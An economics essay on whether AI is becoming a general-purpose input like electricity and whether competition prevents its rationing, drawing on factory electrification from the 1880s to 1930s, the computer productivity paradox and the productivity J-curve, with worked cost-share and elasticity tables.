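# AI as a general-purpose input to growth, and whether competition prevents its rationing

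## What is claimed, and the economic terms it uses

In economics, an input is anything a producer uses to make something else. Flour, ovens and bakers are inputs to bread, and electricity is an input to nearly everything. Many technologists and economists believe that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming as common an input as electricity, one that firms in every industry buy because their work depends on it. Many also believe that any company or country would lose too much by limiting AI while its rivals did not.

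Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a version of both claims on 11 March 2026 at the 2026 Infrastructure Summit that the asset manager BlackRock hosted in Washington. In Rev's transcript of the talk, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he describes a future in which OpenAI supplies intelligence much as a power company supplies electricity, and customers "buy it from us on a meter". The meter counts tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure and bill use. Altman expected every company that sells AI models to end up in the business of selling tokens, and expected demand to keep rising.

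Altman saw supply as the problem. OpenAI had always been short of compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. When there is too little, Altman said, the company cannot sell what customers want, or the price climbs until AI goes to rich people, or society starts making "central planning decisions" about which uses deserve the "limited compute supply" (the transcript garbles that last phrase, which Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) gives correctly). Altman said such planning almost always goes badly, and that the best course was to "just flood the market".

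Altman sells the product he is describing. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and, by his own account, was spending heavily on data centres well before the revenue to pay for them arrived. The interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs BlackRock's infrastructure investment arm and, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out, sits on OpenAI's board. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they mean the talk is good evidence only of what the industry claims, not of whether the claim is true. Altman's position also changed. After a security breach that summer, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

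### Two arguments that can come apart

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls AI "plausibly" the newest general-purpose technology, meaning a technology that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he suggested that AI may replace human thinking more generally than any earlier technology has, and that it is likely to become the main source of any nation's economic and military power. Amodei's claim needs a good deal more evidence than Syverson's, because it is about a substitute for the most important input there is and not only about many useful applications.

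The second argument is about rivalry, and it has several versions that people tend to confuse. One concerns the companies that build AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Another concerns countries as users of AI. Altman warned the Washington audience that the United States would lose its economic advantage if it adopted AI more slowly than other countries. A third concerns ordinary firms, which supposedly must buy as much AI as their competitors do or lose customers to them. Evidence for one version does not necessarily support the others. For example, a software company may have no choice about using AI even if the few companies that build the best models could, in principle, agree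 on a slower schedule.

People who accept the rivalry argument also disagree about how to respond to it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman's remedy for scarcity was more supply, whereas the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once. By September, Amodei had published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in Global Times, reported that Elon Musk agreed within hours and that Altman promised similar steps. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin doubted that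 a slowdown would follow, because the companies' incentives work against it.

Either argument could hold without the other. Few inputs are used as widely across the economy as oil, yet in the 1970s the Arab oil embargo and coordinated action by OPEC, the exporting countries' cartel, deliberately limited its supply. Conversely, two hostile armies might be unable to stop copying each other's weapons, even if the weapons contribute nothing to the rest of the economy. So even if AI resembles electricity, someone may still be able to limit it.

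### What an input contributes to growth

Over the long run, growth in income per person depends on productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from its inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes two main measures of productivity. One, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. An accounting office that completes 100 tax returns in 400 hours of work has a labour productivity of a quarter of a return per hour. If the office buys an AI service and completes 120 returns in the same 400 hours, its labour productivity rises by 20%.

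That figure overstates the office's gain in efficiency because it leaves out the cost of the AI service. Total factor productivity, which BLS describes as the efficiency with which producers use their combined inputs, includes that cost. If the AI service and the computers to run it raised the office's combined inputs by 5%, output per unit of combined input would rise by about 14% (1.20 divided by 1.05). Syverson prefers labour productivity for its simplicity but notes that it can rise just because workers have more equipment. Because AI requires enormous spending on data centres, the difference between the two measures could be large.

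Both measures use real output, which is output adjusted for changes in price. This affects how to read Altman's remark, in his talk, that he could imagine living standards rising for years while gross domestic product (GDP), as governments now measure it, went "down and down". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported this as a forecast that standard economic yardsticks might plummet. Falling prices shrink GDP in current dollars, but they do not by themselves shrink real GDP unless statisticians underestimate how much cheaper or better the goods have become.

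How much can one input add? Its cost share, the part of total production cost that goes on it, is the natural place to start. At Stripe, a payments company, tokens take about 1% of operating expenses, according to its co-founder John Collison, whom Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, under certain conditions, the share is nearly all one needs to know. David Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains the result, which economists call Hulten's theorem and which amounts to a simple cost-share rule:

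growth in total output ≈ the input's share × the improvement in the input

The share is the input's part of costs for a single firm, and its total sales relative to GDP for a whole economy. Oil sales normally equal about 2% of GDP, so if oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by about 0.02%. The structure of supply chains, the ease of finding alternatives and the speed at which workers change jobs do not affect this result because the theorem assumes perfect competition, in which every buyer pays the same price and buys until the last unit is worth exactly that price. Spending on an input then measures what a little more of it would add to output.

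The rule predicts a small effect from any technology that costs little, but it is known to fail in some cases, and oil is the standard example. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) observes that sharp rises in the price of oil have come before almost all US recessions, which is far more damage than an industry of that size should be able to do. Baqaee and Farhi explain why. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 as supply shrank, so a shock of a given size did four times as much harm in 1980 as in 1972. Applying the rule with the 1972 share would have understated the damage about threefold. The rule is meant for small changes, and a big change alters the share itself.

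Which way it moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are hard to swap when the elasticity is below 1, as for a taxi firm that cannot make up for missing fuel by hiring more drivers, and easy to swap when it is above 1, as with gas and electric heating for someone building a new house. Syverson applies the same distinction to jobs, where AI lowers demand for workers it can replace and raises demand for workers whose skills it makes more useful.

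An example shows how much this number matters. Suppose AI makes up 1% of a firm's costs, and its price changes while all other prices stay the same. If *s* is AI's cost share, *p* is its new price as a multiple of the old one and σ is the elasticity, then under the standard textbook formula the firm's cost per unit of output changes by a factor of [*s*·*p*^(1−σ) + 1 − *s*]^(1/(1−σ)), which becomes *p*^*s* when σ is exactly 1.

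| Elasticity of substitution | AI's price falls by 90% | AI's price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to swap) | unit cost falls 1.4% | unit cost rises 4.4% |
| 1 | unit cost falls 2.3% | unit cost rises 2.3% |
| 2 (easy to swap) | unit cost falls 8.3% | unit cost rises 0.9% |

When AI and other inputs are hard to substitute for each other, as with oil, a shortage of AI hurts the firm, but abundant AI helps little because the firm soon runs short of everything else. If AI's price rises tenfold, its share of costs goes from 1% to about 3%. When substitution is easy, abundant AI brings large gains because the firm moves more and more of its work over to AI, whose share of costs climbs to about 9% even though it has become cheap. A shortage then does little harm, since the firm returns to its old methods.

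Altman's case relies on both large gains from abundance and serious harm from scarcity, but no single elasticity in the table produces both. Both could still occur over time if firms find it easy to replace other inputs with AI at first, then find it hard to switch back after reorganising around it and losing the old skills. Relying on this explanation would require evidence that firms become dependent in this way.

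Small differences in growth rates add up over the years. Syverson compares US labour productivity growth of about 1.5% a year in the 2010s with about 2.2% since mid-2022. After ten years, output per hour would be 16% higher than at the start at the lower rate and 24% higher at the higher rate. The faster growth would leave income per person about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been after ten years, and about 23% higher after thirty. Under the cost-share rule, an input with a constant 1% share of costs would have to double in efficiency every year to supply the extra 0.7 percentage points on its own, while an input with a 10% share would have to improve by about 7% a year. Both figures leave out any extra investment that the improvement attracts. A forecast of fast growth from AI therefore usually implies that AI's share of costs will become large.

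### Rationing, restraint and thrift

Rationing means limiting the use of something. A seller can ration by price, letting it rise until enough buyers give up. This first cuts the uses that bring in the least money, which may not be the ones that matter least. An advertising agency, for example, can outbid a rural clinic. A seller, an employer or a government can instead ration by quota, giving each user a fixed amount, as a company does when it caps each employee's monthly spending on AI. Quotas protect people with little money, but somebody has to decide who gets how much, which is the planning that Altman objects to. A supplier or a government can also withhold something, so that some buyers cannot have it at any price. A developer does this when it finishes a model and does not release it, and a government does it when it bans the export of advanced chips to a rival.

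Altman's list of the problems a shortage causes covers price and quotas but leaves out withholding, where a supplier refuses to serve a customer. More data centres would ease a shortage but would not help that customer. Altman himself, in a later talk at Stanford that Li Jia reported in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, expected compute to stay short, in some sense, for as long as AI keeps improving.

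Competition also affects these forms of rationing differently. When chips are physically scarce, competition among buyers drives up the price and so causes rationing by price. Competition could defeat withholding, because a customer whom one company turns away can go to another, though the customer may lose something by switching. In Belgian data, Baqaee and colleagues found that when manufacturers lose 1% of their suppliers, their costs per unit rise by around 0.3%. The effect would be zero in a perfectly competitive market, where every supplier has an equally good replacement.

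According to the rivalry argument, restraint will not last. Restraint means using or supplying less AI than would be privately profitable, for the sake of a wider benefit. Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 a month for an AI service that saves it $8,000 of work. If it cancels, it is being thrifty, and its competitors will probably do the same. If the service saves $15,000 and the firm cancels because its partners worry about what the technology is doing to the profession, it is exercising restraint and giving up $5,000 a month that a rival can collect. Competition favors thrift but works against restraint, so a wave of companies cutting their AI budgets is evidence against the rivalry argument only if the AI they gave up was paying for itself.

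Amodei gives an example that seems to count as restraint. Some AI companies have said that they will bear "meaningful commercial costs" to stop their models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Other cases are less clear. OpenAI paused its model training after the breach in the summer of 2026, and a company may do that to protect outsiders, itself, or both. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the September calls for a slowdown were an attempt by the market leaders to preserve their dominance. If a slowdown would raise the leaders' profits, asking for one costs them nothing and does not count as restraint.

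## Electricity in factories and homes, 1880s to 1930s

People who expect AI to become an input to everything usually cite electricity as a precedent. American manufacturers first ran machines on electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, and by 1929 motors supplied more than three-quarters of the power for their machinery. Output per hour grew at an ordinary pace for most of that time and then jumped in the 1920s. Economists disagree about why the jump came so late and how much of it electricity caused, but they agree that access to electricity was unequal. Access depended on price and distance, and in wartime on government decisions.

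### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A large factory of the 1880s ran on a single source of power, usually a steam engine or a water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the system using engineering journals of the time. The engine turned iron or steel rods, called line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter rods and from there down to the machines. All the shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even if only one machine was working. Between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts. Fire could spread through the holes that let belts pass between floors, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

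The first factories to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts, belts and pulleys, an arrangement known as electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement, near the steam engines it had replaced, drove 1,200 looms with power from a dam upriver. Small workshops had a further reason to switch, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* quotes an 1891 lecture in which the engineer Louis Bell put the usual charge for running a motor at $6 per horsepower a month. At that price, five horsepower cost no more per day than the wage of the man who would otherwise have tended the engine. A big plant with its own efficient engine had much less to gain.

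During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric was probably the first to do this on a large scale, at its plant in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in some 40 shops. Group drive saved power because a shop could stop its motor when it had no work, and a breakdown stopped one shop instead of the factory. Short shafts could also point in any direction, so owners could bring related machines together in one department. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings off the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a single engine. The machines in each group still stood in line under a shaft, however.

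Unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor, eliminated the shafts. Managers could now put each machine where the sequence of operations called for it, and move it later without disturbing the others. Cranes could carry material anywhere in the building because nothing hung in their way. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, and firms could build single-storey factories in which material flowed from one end to the other (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

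Savings on power had little to do with the adoption of unit drive. Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often had five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product. A manufacturer who cut coal use by a quarter, which was a good result for group drive, therefore saved less than 1% of total costs. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drives "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts.

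Electricity helped manufacturers produce more. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20% or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising reports from manufacturers who had chosen electricity and were pleased with it, so the range probably overstates the typical factory's gain. Even a third of that gain would have been worth many times the saving on coal.

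### The surge of the 1920s

Electric motors supplied a steadily rising share of factory power, but output per hour did not rise in step. The shares below are Devine's figures for US manufacturing. The growth rates come from the economist John Kendrick's productivity index, which Devine used.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power | Steam engines' share of power | Growth in output per hour over the preceding ten years |
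|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, but output per hour grew more slowly than in any other decade in the table. David and Wright found a similar pattern in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew less than 1% a year for about three decades and then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

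*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the Stanford economic historian Paul David, made this delay famous. Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. According to History News Network's summary of the paper, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, although New York and London had had generating stations since 1881. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version from 1989, treated the two machines as "general purpose engines" around which whole ways of producing things had to form.

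In David's account, the main obstacle was that the old factories still worked. An owner who had already paid for a steam engine and a multi-storey building would compare the running costs of the old plant with the full cost of a new one, so the new one had to be far better to justify the switch. Most owners therefore waited until something wore out or they needed to expand, and in the meantime attached motors to the existing shafts. Favourable investment conditions in the 1920s led firms to build new plants, which could use unit drive from the start.

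Machine design and the price of electricity also had to change. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Engineers were arguing about the merits of group drive as late as 1926. Electricity was expensive for many factories until about 1914 to 1917, when utilities' rates, adjusted for inflation, began to fall substantially.

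Syverson cites David's paper as an example of the intangible investments, such as training workers and reorganising firms, that a technology needs before it pays off. Standard accounts rarely record these as investment, which produces the "J-curve" in productivity statistics. Group drive cut coal use by 20% to 25% and let firms form specialised departments well before anyone had a fully rebuilt plant. A reader's comment beneath Syverson's essay therefore overstates the case when it objects that David's factories got nothing from electricity until they rebuilt entirely, so that productivity should jump at a threshold instead of climbing along a curve. But the largest gains probably did depend on removing the last shaft, because even one remaining shaft fixed the position of every machine it drove.

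David and Wright credit only part of the surge to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year to the United States in the decade before 1914. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Steadier workers suited electrified plants, where one careless person could disrupt fast, continuous production. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other, since the industries that gained most in output per hour also tended to gain most in output per unit of capital. If they are right, the factory boom depended on an unrelated change in the labour market as well as on the delayed effect of electricity.

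### How much of the growth came from electricity

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) re-estimated American productivity from 1899 to 1941, industry by industry. Earlier researchers had relied on Kendrick's 1961 figures, which made little allowance for better-educated workers. This was a serious omission because high-school enrolment among 14- to 17-year-olds rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. Counting schooling as an input raised the estimated growth in labour quality from 0.3% to about 0.8% a year, and lowered that of total factor productivity from 1.7% to 1.3%.

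They then measured how much of that 1.3% came from four groups of technology that the economist Robert Gordon calls the great inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment. Together the four account for just under 40%, so electricity alone accounts for less. Construction, farming and food processing also sometimes contributed a great deal.

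This method credits each industry with its own productivity growth. David claims that electricity raised productivity in the industries that used it, an effect this method would miss. Bakker and colleagues therefore also tested whether productivity growth sped up more in manufacturing industries that added more electric motor power per hour of labour. They concluded that such spillovers did not drive productivity growth, and instead credited an American economy that was unusually good at letting efficient firms replace inefficient ones. They warn that there is no agreed way to measure spillovers and that their results need caution. With spillovers included, the four great inventions could explain 55% of productivity growth in the 1930s.

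Bakker and colleagues and David and Wright both found that growth was broad, but interpreted this in opposite ways. David and Wright see the simultaneous speedup in nearly every branch of manufacturing as evidence of a common cause, with electric power the obvious candidate. Bakker and colleagues see growth in dozens of unrelated industries over four decades as evidence that the country had many sources of progress. The two accounts also cover different periods and sectors. Manufacturing produced only about a quarter of private output, so even a large change there could leave much of the economy unaffected. In the 1920s, however, Kendrick estimates that productivity rose 76% in manufacturing and 22% in the private economy as a whole, so manufacturing supplied well over half of the total gain. Electricity could have been decisive in factories during the 1920s and still have played a modest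 part in the country's growth over the four decades.

National averages may also exaggerate the delay. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries across large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so being near a hydroelectric plant mattered a lot. Industries that had always needed more power had the most to gain from cheap electricity. The researchers tested whether the productivity gap between these industries and the rest widened more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away.

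Electricity raised output per worker quickly where hydropower made it cheap. In counties close to hydropower, the advantage of energy-intensive industries was visible by 1900, and by 1920 output per worker had grown about 10% more in an industry near the top of the range for energy use than in one near the bottom. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries were also using more capital and a wider variety of occupations, with fewer medium-skilled craftsmen and more low-skilled workers. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored geography and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag before productivity rose. They infer that most early adopters outside these areas had little to gain because their power was not yet cheap.

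This is better evidence on timing than the national series, because it compares places and industries with more electricity to those with less. It is limited as evidence on size, because a difference between counties does not show how much the whole country gained, the sample covers only cities, and output per worker rises partly because workers have more equipment. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and their average wages rose, although Damron describes the effects on workers as mixed. Neither study rules out David's explanation for older plants far from cheap power, but together they make it unlikely that reorganising a factory always took decades.

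### Who got power, and on what terms

A large factory could make its own electricity, much as a company can now run an open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57% of it. Steam turbines had made electricity much cheaper per unit from very large power stations than from small ones, and alternating current allowed one station to serve a wide area.

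Electricity spread through regulated monopolies, not through competition between utilities. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, merged small utilities into one large system, and in 1907 American states began to give power companies the sole right to serve an area if they let a state commission supervise their prices. David and Wright add that state regulation freed the utilities from town and city governments and made it easier for them to raise capital. The companies also had reason to sell as much power as they could. Their stations were busiest in the evening, when people turned on lights, so supplying factories by day cost little extra. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering work for free. Small firms got electricity for the first time. Many of them had been renting space in buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft.

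Access to electricity at home also depended on price and location. According to the Census Bureau's historical figures, the share of town and city homes with electricity rose from just under half in 1920 to about 85% in 1930, while the share of farms with it rose from under 2% to about 10%. A mile of line that served dozens of customers in a town might serve two or three in the country, so utilities either stayed away or asked farmers to pay for the line. Most farms therefore went without power, though no official had to decide that they should. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines, and by 1940 about a third of farms had power.

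During the First World War, the US government rationed electricity and coal by order. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned the electricity that companies generated at Niagara Falls and reserved it for war production. An International Paper mill that relied on the same water lost its supply for most of 1918, and the Supreme Court later ordered the government to compensate the company. In January 1918 the federal Fuel Administration closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days to save coal. A government with a strong enough reason and control over the supply could therefore limit even an input that industry badly wanted. Competition between firms did not prevent this because the orders bound all of them at once. These limits ended soon after the war, while farms waited decades for electricity.

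### What a shortage costs

The cost-share rule can badly understate the harm from a large loss of power. If power is at most 3% of a factory's costs, the rule implies that losing some of it should do little harm. But an input's share of costs grows when it is scarce and hard to replace, as Baqaee and Farhi explained for oil in 2019.

A standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution makes the point. Suppose an input takes 3% of costs, and let *E* be the quantity available as a multiple of the usual quantity, with every other input unchanged. Output, also as a multiple of its usual level, is

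[0.03·*E*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.97]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *E*^0.03. Take σ = 0.2, for an input that is very hard to replace. The exponent on *E* is then −4, and half raised to the power −4 is 16. Inside the brackets that gives 0.03 × 16 + 0.97 = 1.45, and 1.45 raised to the power −1/4 is 0.911. Halving an input that costs 3% has cut output by about 9%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Input falls by 90% | Input halves | Input doubles |
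|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (very hard to replace) | output falls 76% | output falls 9% | output rises 0.7% |
| 1 | output falls 6.7% | output falls 2.1% | output rises 2.1% |
| 2 (easy to replace) | output falls 4.1% | output falls 1.7% | output rises 2.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.2, the loss from halving the input is more than twelve times the gain from doubling it. In a competitive market, the price of the halved input would rise about twentyfold, and its share of costs would go from 3% to 33%. At an elasticity of 2, the price would rise by only 40%, because buyers would switch to substitutes. These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates, and the formula assumes that users give up their least valuable uses first. If an official or a supplier cuts everyone by the same amount, the damage is greater because important uses lose as much as trivial ones.

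Electric power became harder for factories to replace as they electrified. The Ponemah mill kept its shafts, and its steam engines still stood near the new motors, so it could presumably have gone back to steam if the power line failed. A unit-drive factory of the 1920s had no shaft for an engine to turn. Its owner would have had to rebuild the place, or at least install a private generator, to run the machines on coal again. Altman's case for abundant AI requires this kind of dependence.

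For most work, AI today is closer to the Ponemah mill. In offices that use it, the people who used to write the reports, answer customers or check the code are mostly still there and could do that work again, though more slowly. If such a company lost half its AI, it would be nearer the bottom row of the table than the top. There are already exceptions, such as firms that sell AI tutoring, which have nothing to sell when the model is unavailable, even if it is a small share of their costs.

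Several things would make other firms dependent on AI too. If they stop hiring beginners because AI does the beginners' work, in ten years they will have few experienced people who could take over. If they use AI for work that no staff could have handled, such as reading every document in a lawsuit with millions of pages, they have no old method to return to. Systems that pass work from one AI program to another without anyone reading it would be especially hard to run by hand, just as a factory without shafts was hard to run on steam. Having several suppliers helps when one of them fails or refuses service, but much less when chips are short, since all the suppliers need them. A firm could test its dependence by switching its AI off for a week and seeing how much of the work its staff can still do.

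## Computers, the internet and the theory of general-purpose technologies, 1987 to 2021

American factories had electric motors for decades before output per hour jumped, and in the 1980s computers seemed to be following the same course. In 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his theory of growth, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The sentence appeared in a New York Times book review on 12 July, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*.

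*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that US labour productivity grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3% between 1979 and 1994. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the proposed explanations. One was that computers made up only a small part of the country's capital, and under the cost-share rule even rapid improvement in a small input adds little to growth. Other economists blamed mismeasurement, since many computers went to banks, insurers and other service businesses whose output is hard to measure. Paul David expected the gains to come later.

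Syverson estimates that labour productivity grew at nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Solow changed his mind and told the New York Times that "you can now see computers in the productivity statistics". Economists traced much of the acceleration to companies that made computers and chips, and to retailers and wholesalers that used computers to manage stock. The commercial internet also dates from 1995, but few firms had connected to it by then, so it probably prolonged the boom more than it started it.

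Growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk for an Australian workshop, counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning all matured during these slow years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, think this should temper hopes of another boom from information technology.

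### Why inventors and users invest too little

*General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gave economists a theory of such technologies. The Journal of Econometrics published it in 1995. The three marks of a general-purpose technology (wide use, continual improvement and further inventions in the industries that use it) come from this paper. Its main example was semiconductors. A better chip makes it worthwhile for engineers to design a smaller hearing aid or a cheaper computer, and each new product gives chipmakers more customers and more reason to improve the chip.

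This loop runs more slowly than it could because nobody in it gets the full benefit of their own work. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified two externalities, which are effects of a decision on people who had no part in making it.

One problem lies between the inventor and the users. Suppose a chipmaker could spend $100 million on a better chip that would be worth $300 million to its customers. If it could collect only 30% of that value, it would earn $90 million, so it would not make the chip. Software firms face the same problem. A very useful program leads people to buy more chips, but the chipmaker keeps the profit on them, so software firms write fewer such programs than would be worth having. Stronger patents do not solve this, because giving one side more of the value leaves less for the other.

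The other externality is among the users. For example, ten industries might each be able to redesign their products around the chip for $12 million. Each redesign would bring its own industry $10 million. It would also enlarge the market for chips, which would lead the chipmaker to make an improvement worth $0.5 million to each of the ten industries. An industry would therefore get back only $10.5 million from its own redesign and would not go ahead, even though that redesign would be worth $15 million to the ten together. If all ten went ahead, each would end up $3 million better off.

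Investment therefore comes too late and is too small, even when everybody can see what the technology could do. A large customer who commits to buying early can help, as the US armed forces did with semiconductors. A company can also develop both the technology and its applications, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT on its own models, but no AI developer can redesign every hospital, shipyard and tax office itself.

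The theory accounts for benefits but not harms, so it does not show that more AI would be better on balance. It also complicates the claim that no firm can hold back without losing out to rivals. A company can let its rivals pay for the first experiments and then copy whichever ones work, so competition can also give it a reason to wait.

### The productivity J-curve

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994), Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg present a model in which each new general-purpose technology starts a cycle. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while firms develop the equipment and methods that go with the technology, and growth speeds up only when enough of these exist.

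Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics make the slow phase look worse than it is and the fast phase look better. This is because national accountants usually treat retraining and reorganisation as a cost, although a company that pays for them gives up output now to produce more later.

In a simple example, an economy has 100 units of effort a year, each of which produces one unit of output. When a new technology arrives, 5 of those units go into reorganisation each year for five years. Each unit of reorganisation adds a tenth of a unit of output in every later year.

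| Year | Effort spent on reorganisation | Output that statisticians count | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 95.5 | 100.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 96 | 101 |
| 4 | 5 | 96.5 | 101.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 97 | 102 |
| 6 onwards | 0 | 102.5 | 102.5 |

Measured productivity is the counted output divided by 100 units of effort. It falls 5% in year 1, rises slowly for four years and then jumps 5.7% in year 6, although the economy's efficiency stays the same throughout. The statisticians miss 5 units of output in year 1, and by year 6 they are missing an input, the 25 units of accumulated reorganisation, whose yearly contribution of 2.5 units they credit to greater efficiency. Output per hour really is 2.5% higher by then, so people are better off, but total factor productivity only appears to have risen. If the technology also made work more efficient,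 that gain would be additional.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in a formula. For one type of equipment,

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

where growth on the left means growth in total factor productivity, *s* is spending on the equipment as a share of output, and *m* is the total investment, counted and uncounted, that goes with each dollar of counted spending. Suppose firms spend 2% of output on computers, and each dollar brings $2 of uncounted retraining and redesign, so that *m* is 3. While computer investment grows 20% a year and the stock of computers 10%, measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment growth slows to 5% while the stock still grows 10%, measured growth is 0.2 points too high. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error in growth disappears,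 however much retraining still goes on.

Nobody records *m*, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. Among US listed companies from 1961 to 2017, a dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, and a dollar of accumulated research and development with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on the controls. They attribute the excess to the value investors place on hidden assets, and partly to the difficulty of copying those assets quickly.

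Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to computer hardware and software, and estimated that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The estimate for 2017 also appears in the 2021 published version of the paper. These corrections to the level of productivity are large, but they do little to explain why the boom ended. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017, whereas labour productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after the boom. The gap had evidently been widening before 2004 too, so the correction to the slowdown is less than 0.3 points.

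### What would count against the J-curve

One objection to the J-curve is that people can use it to excuse any disappointing number. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores companies on how much they could gain from AI, offers it as the "definitive answer" to managers who ask where their returns are. It allows for a lag of 20 to 30 years with major technologies. When a study found that chatbots had had almost no effect on pay, hours or employment, the newsletter Faster, Please! called the result "exactly what economists would expect". Productivity growth then picked up, and Fortune's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson saw the United States moving into the curve's "harvest phase".

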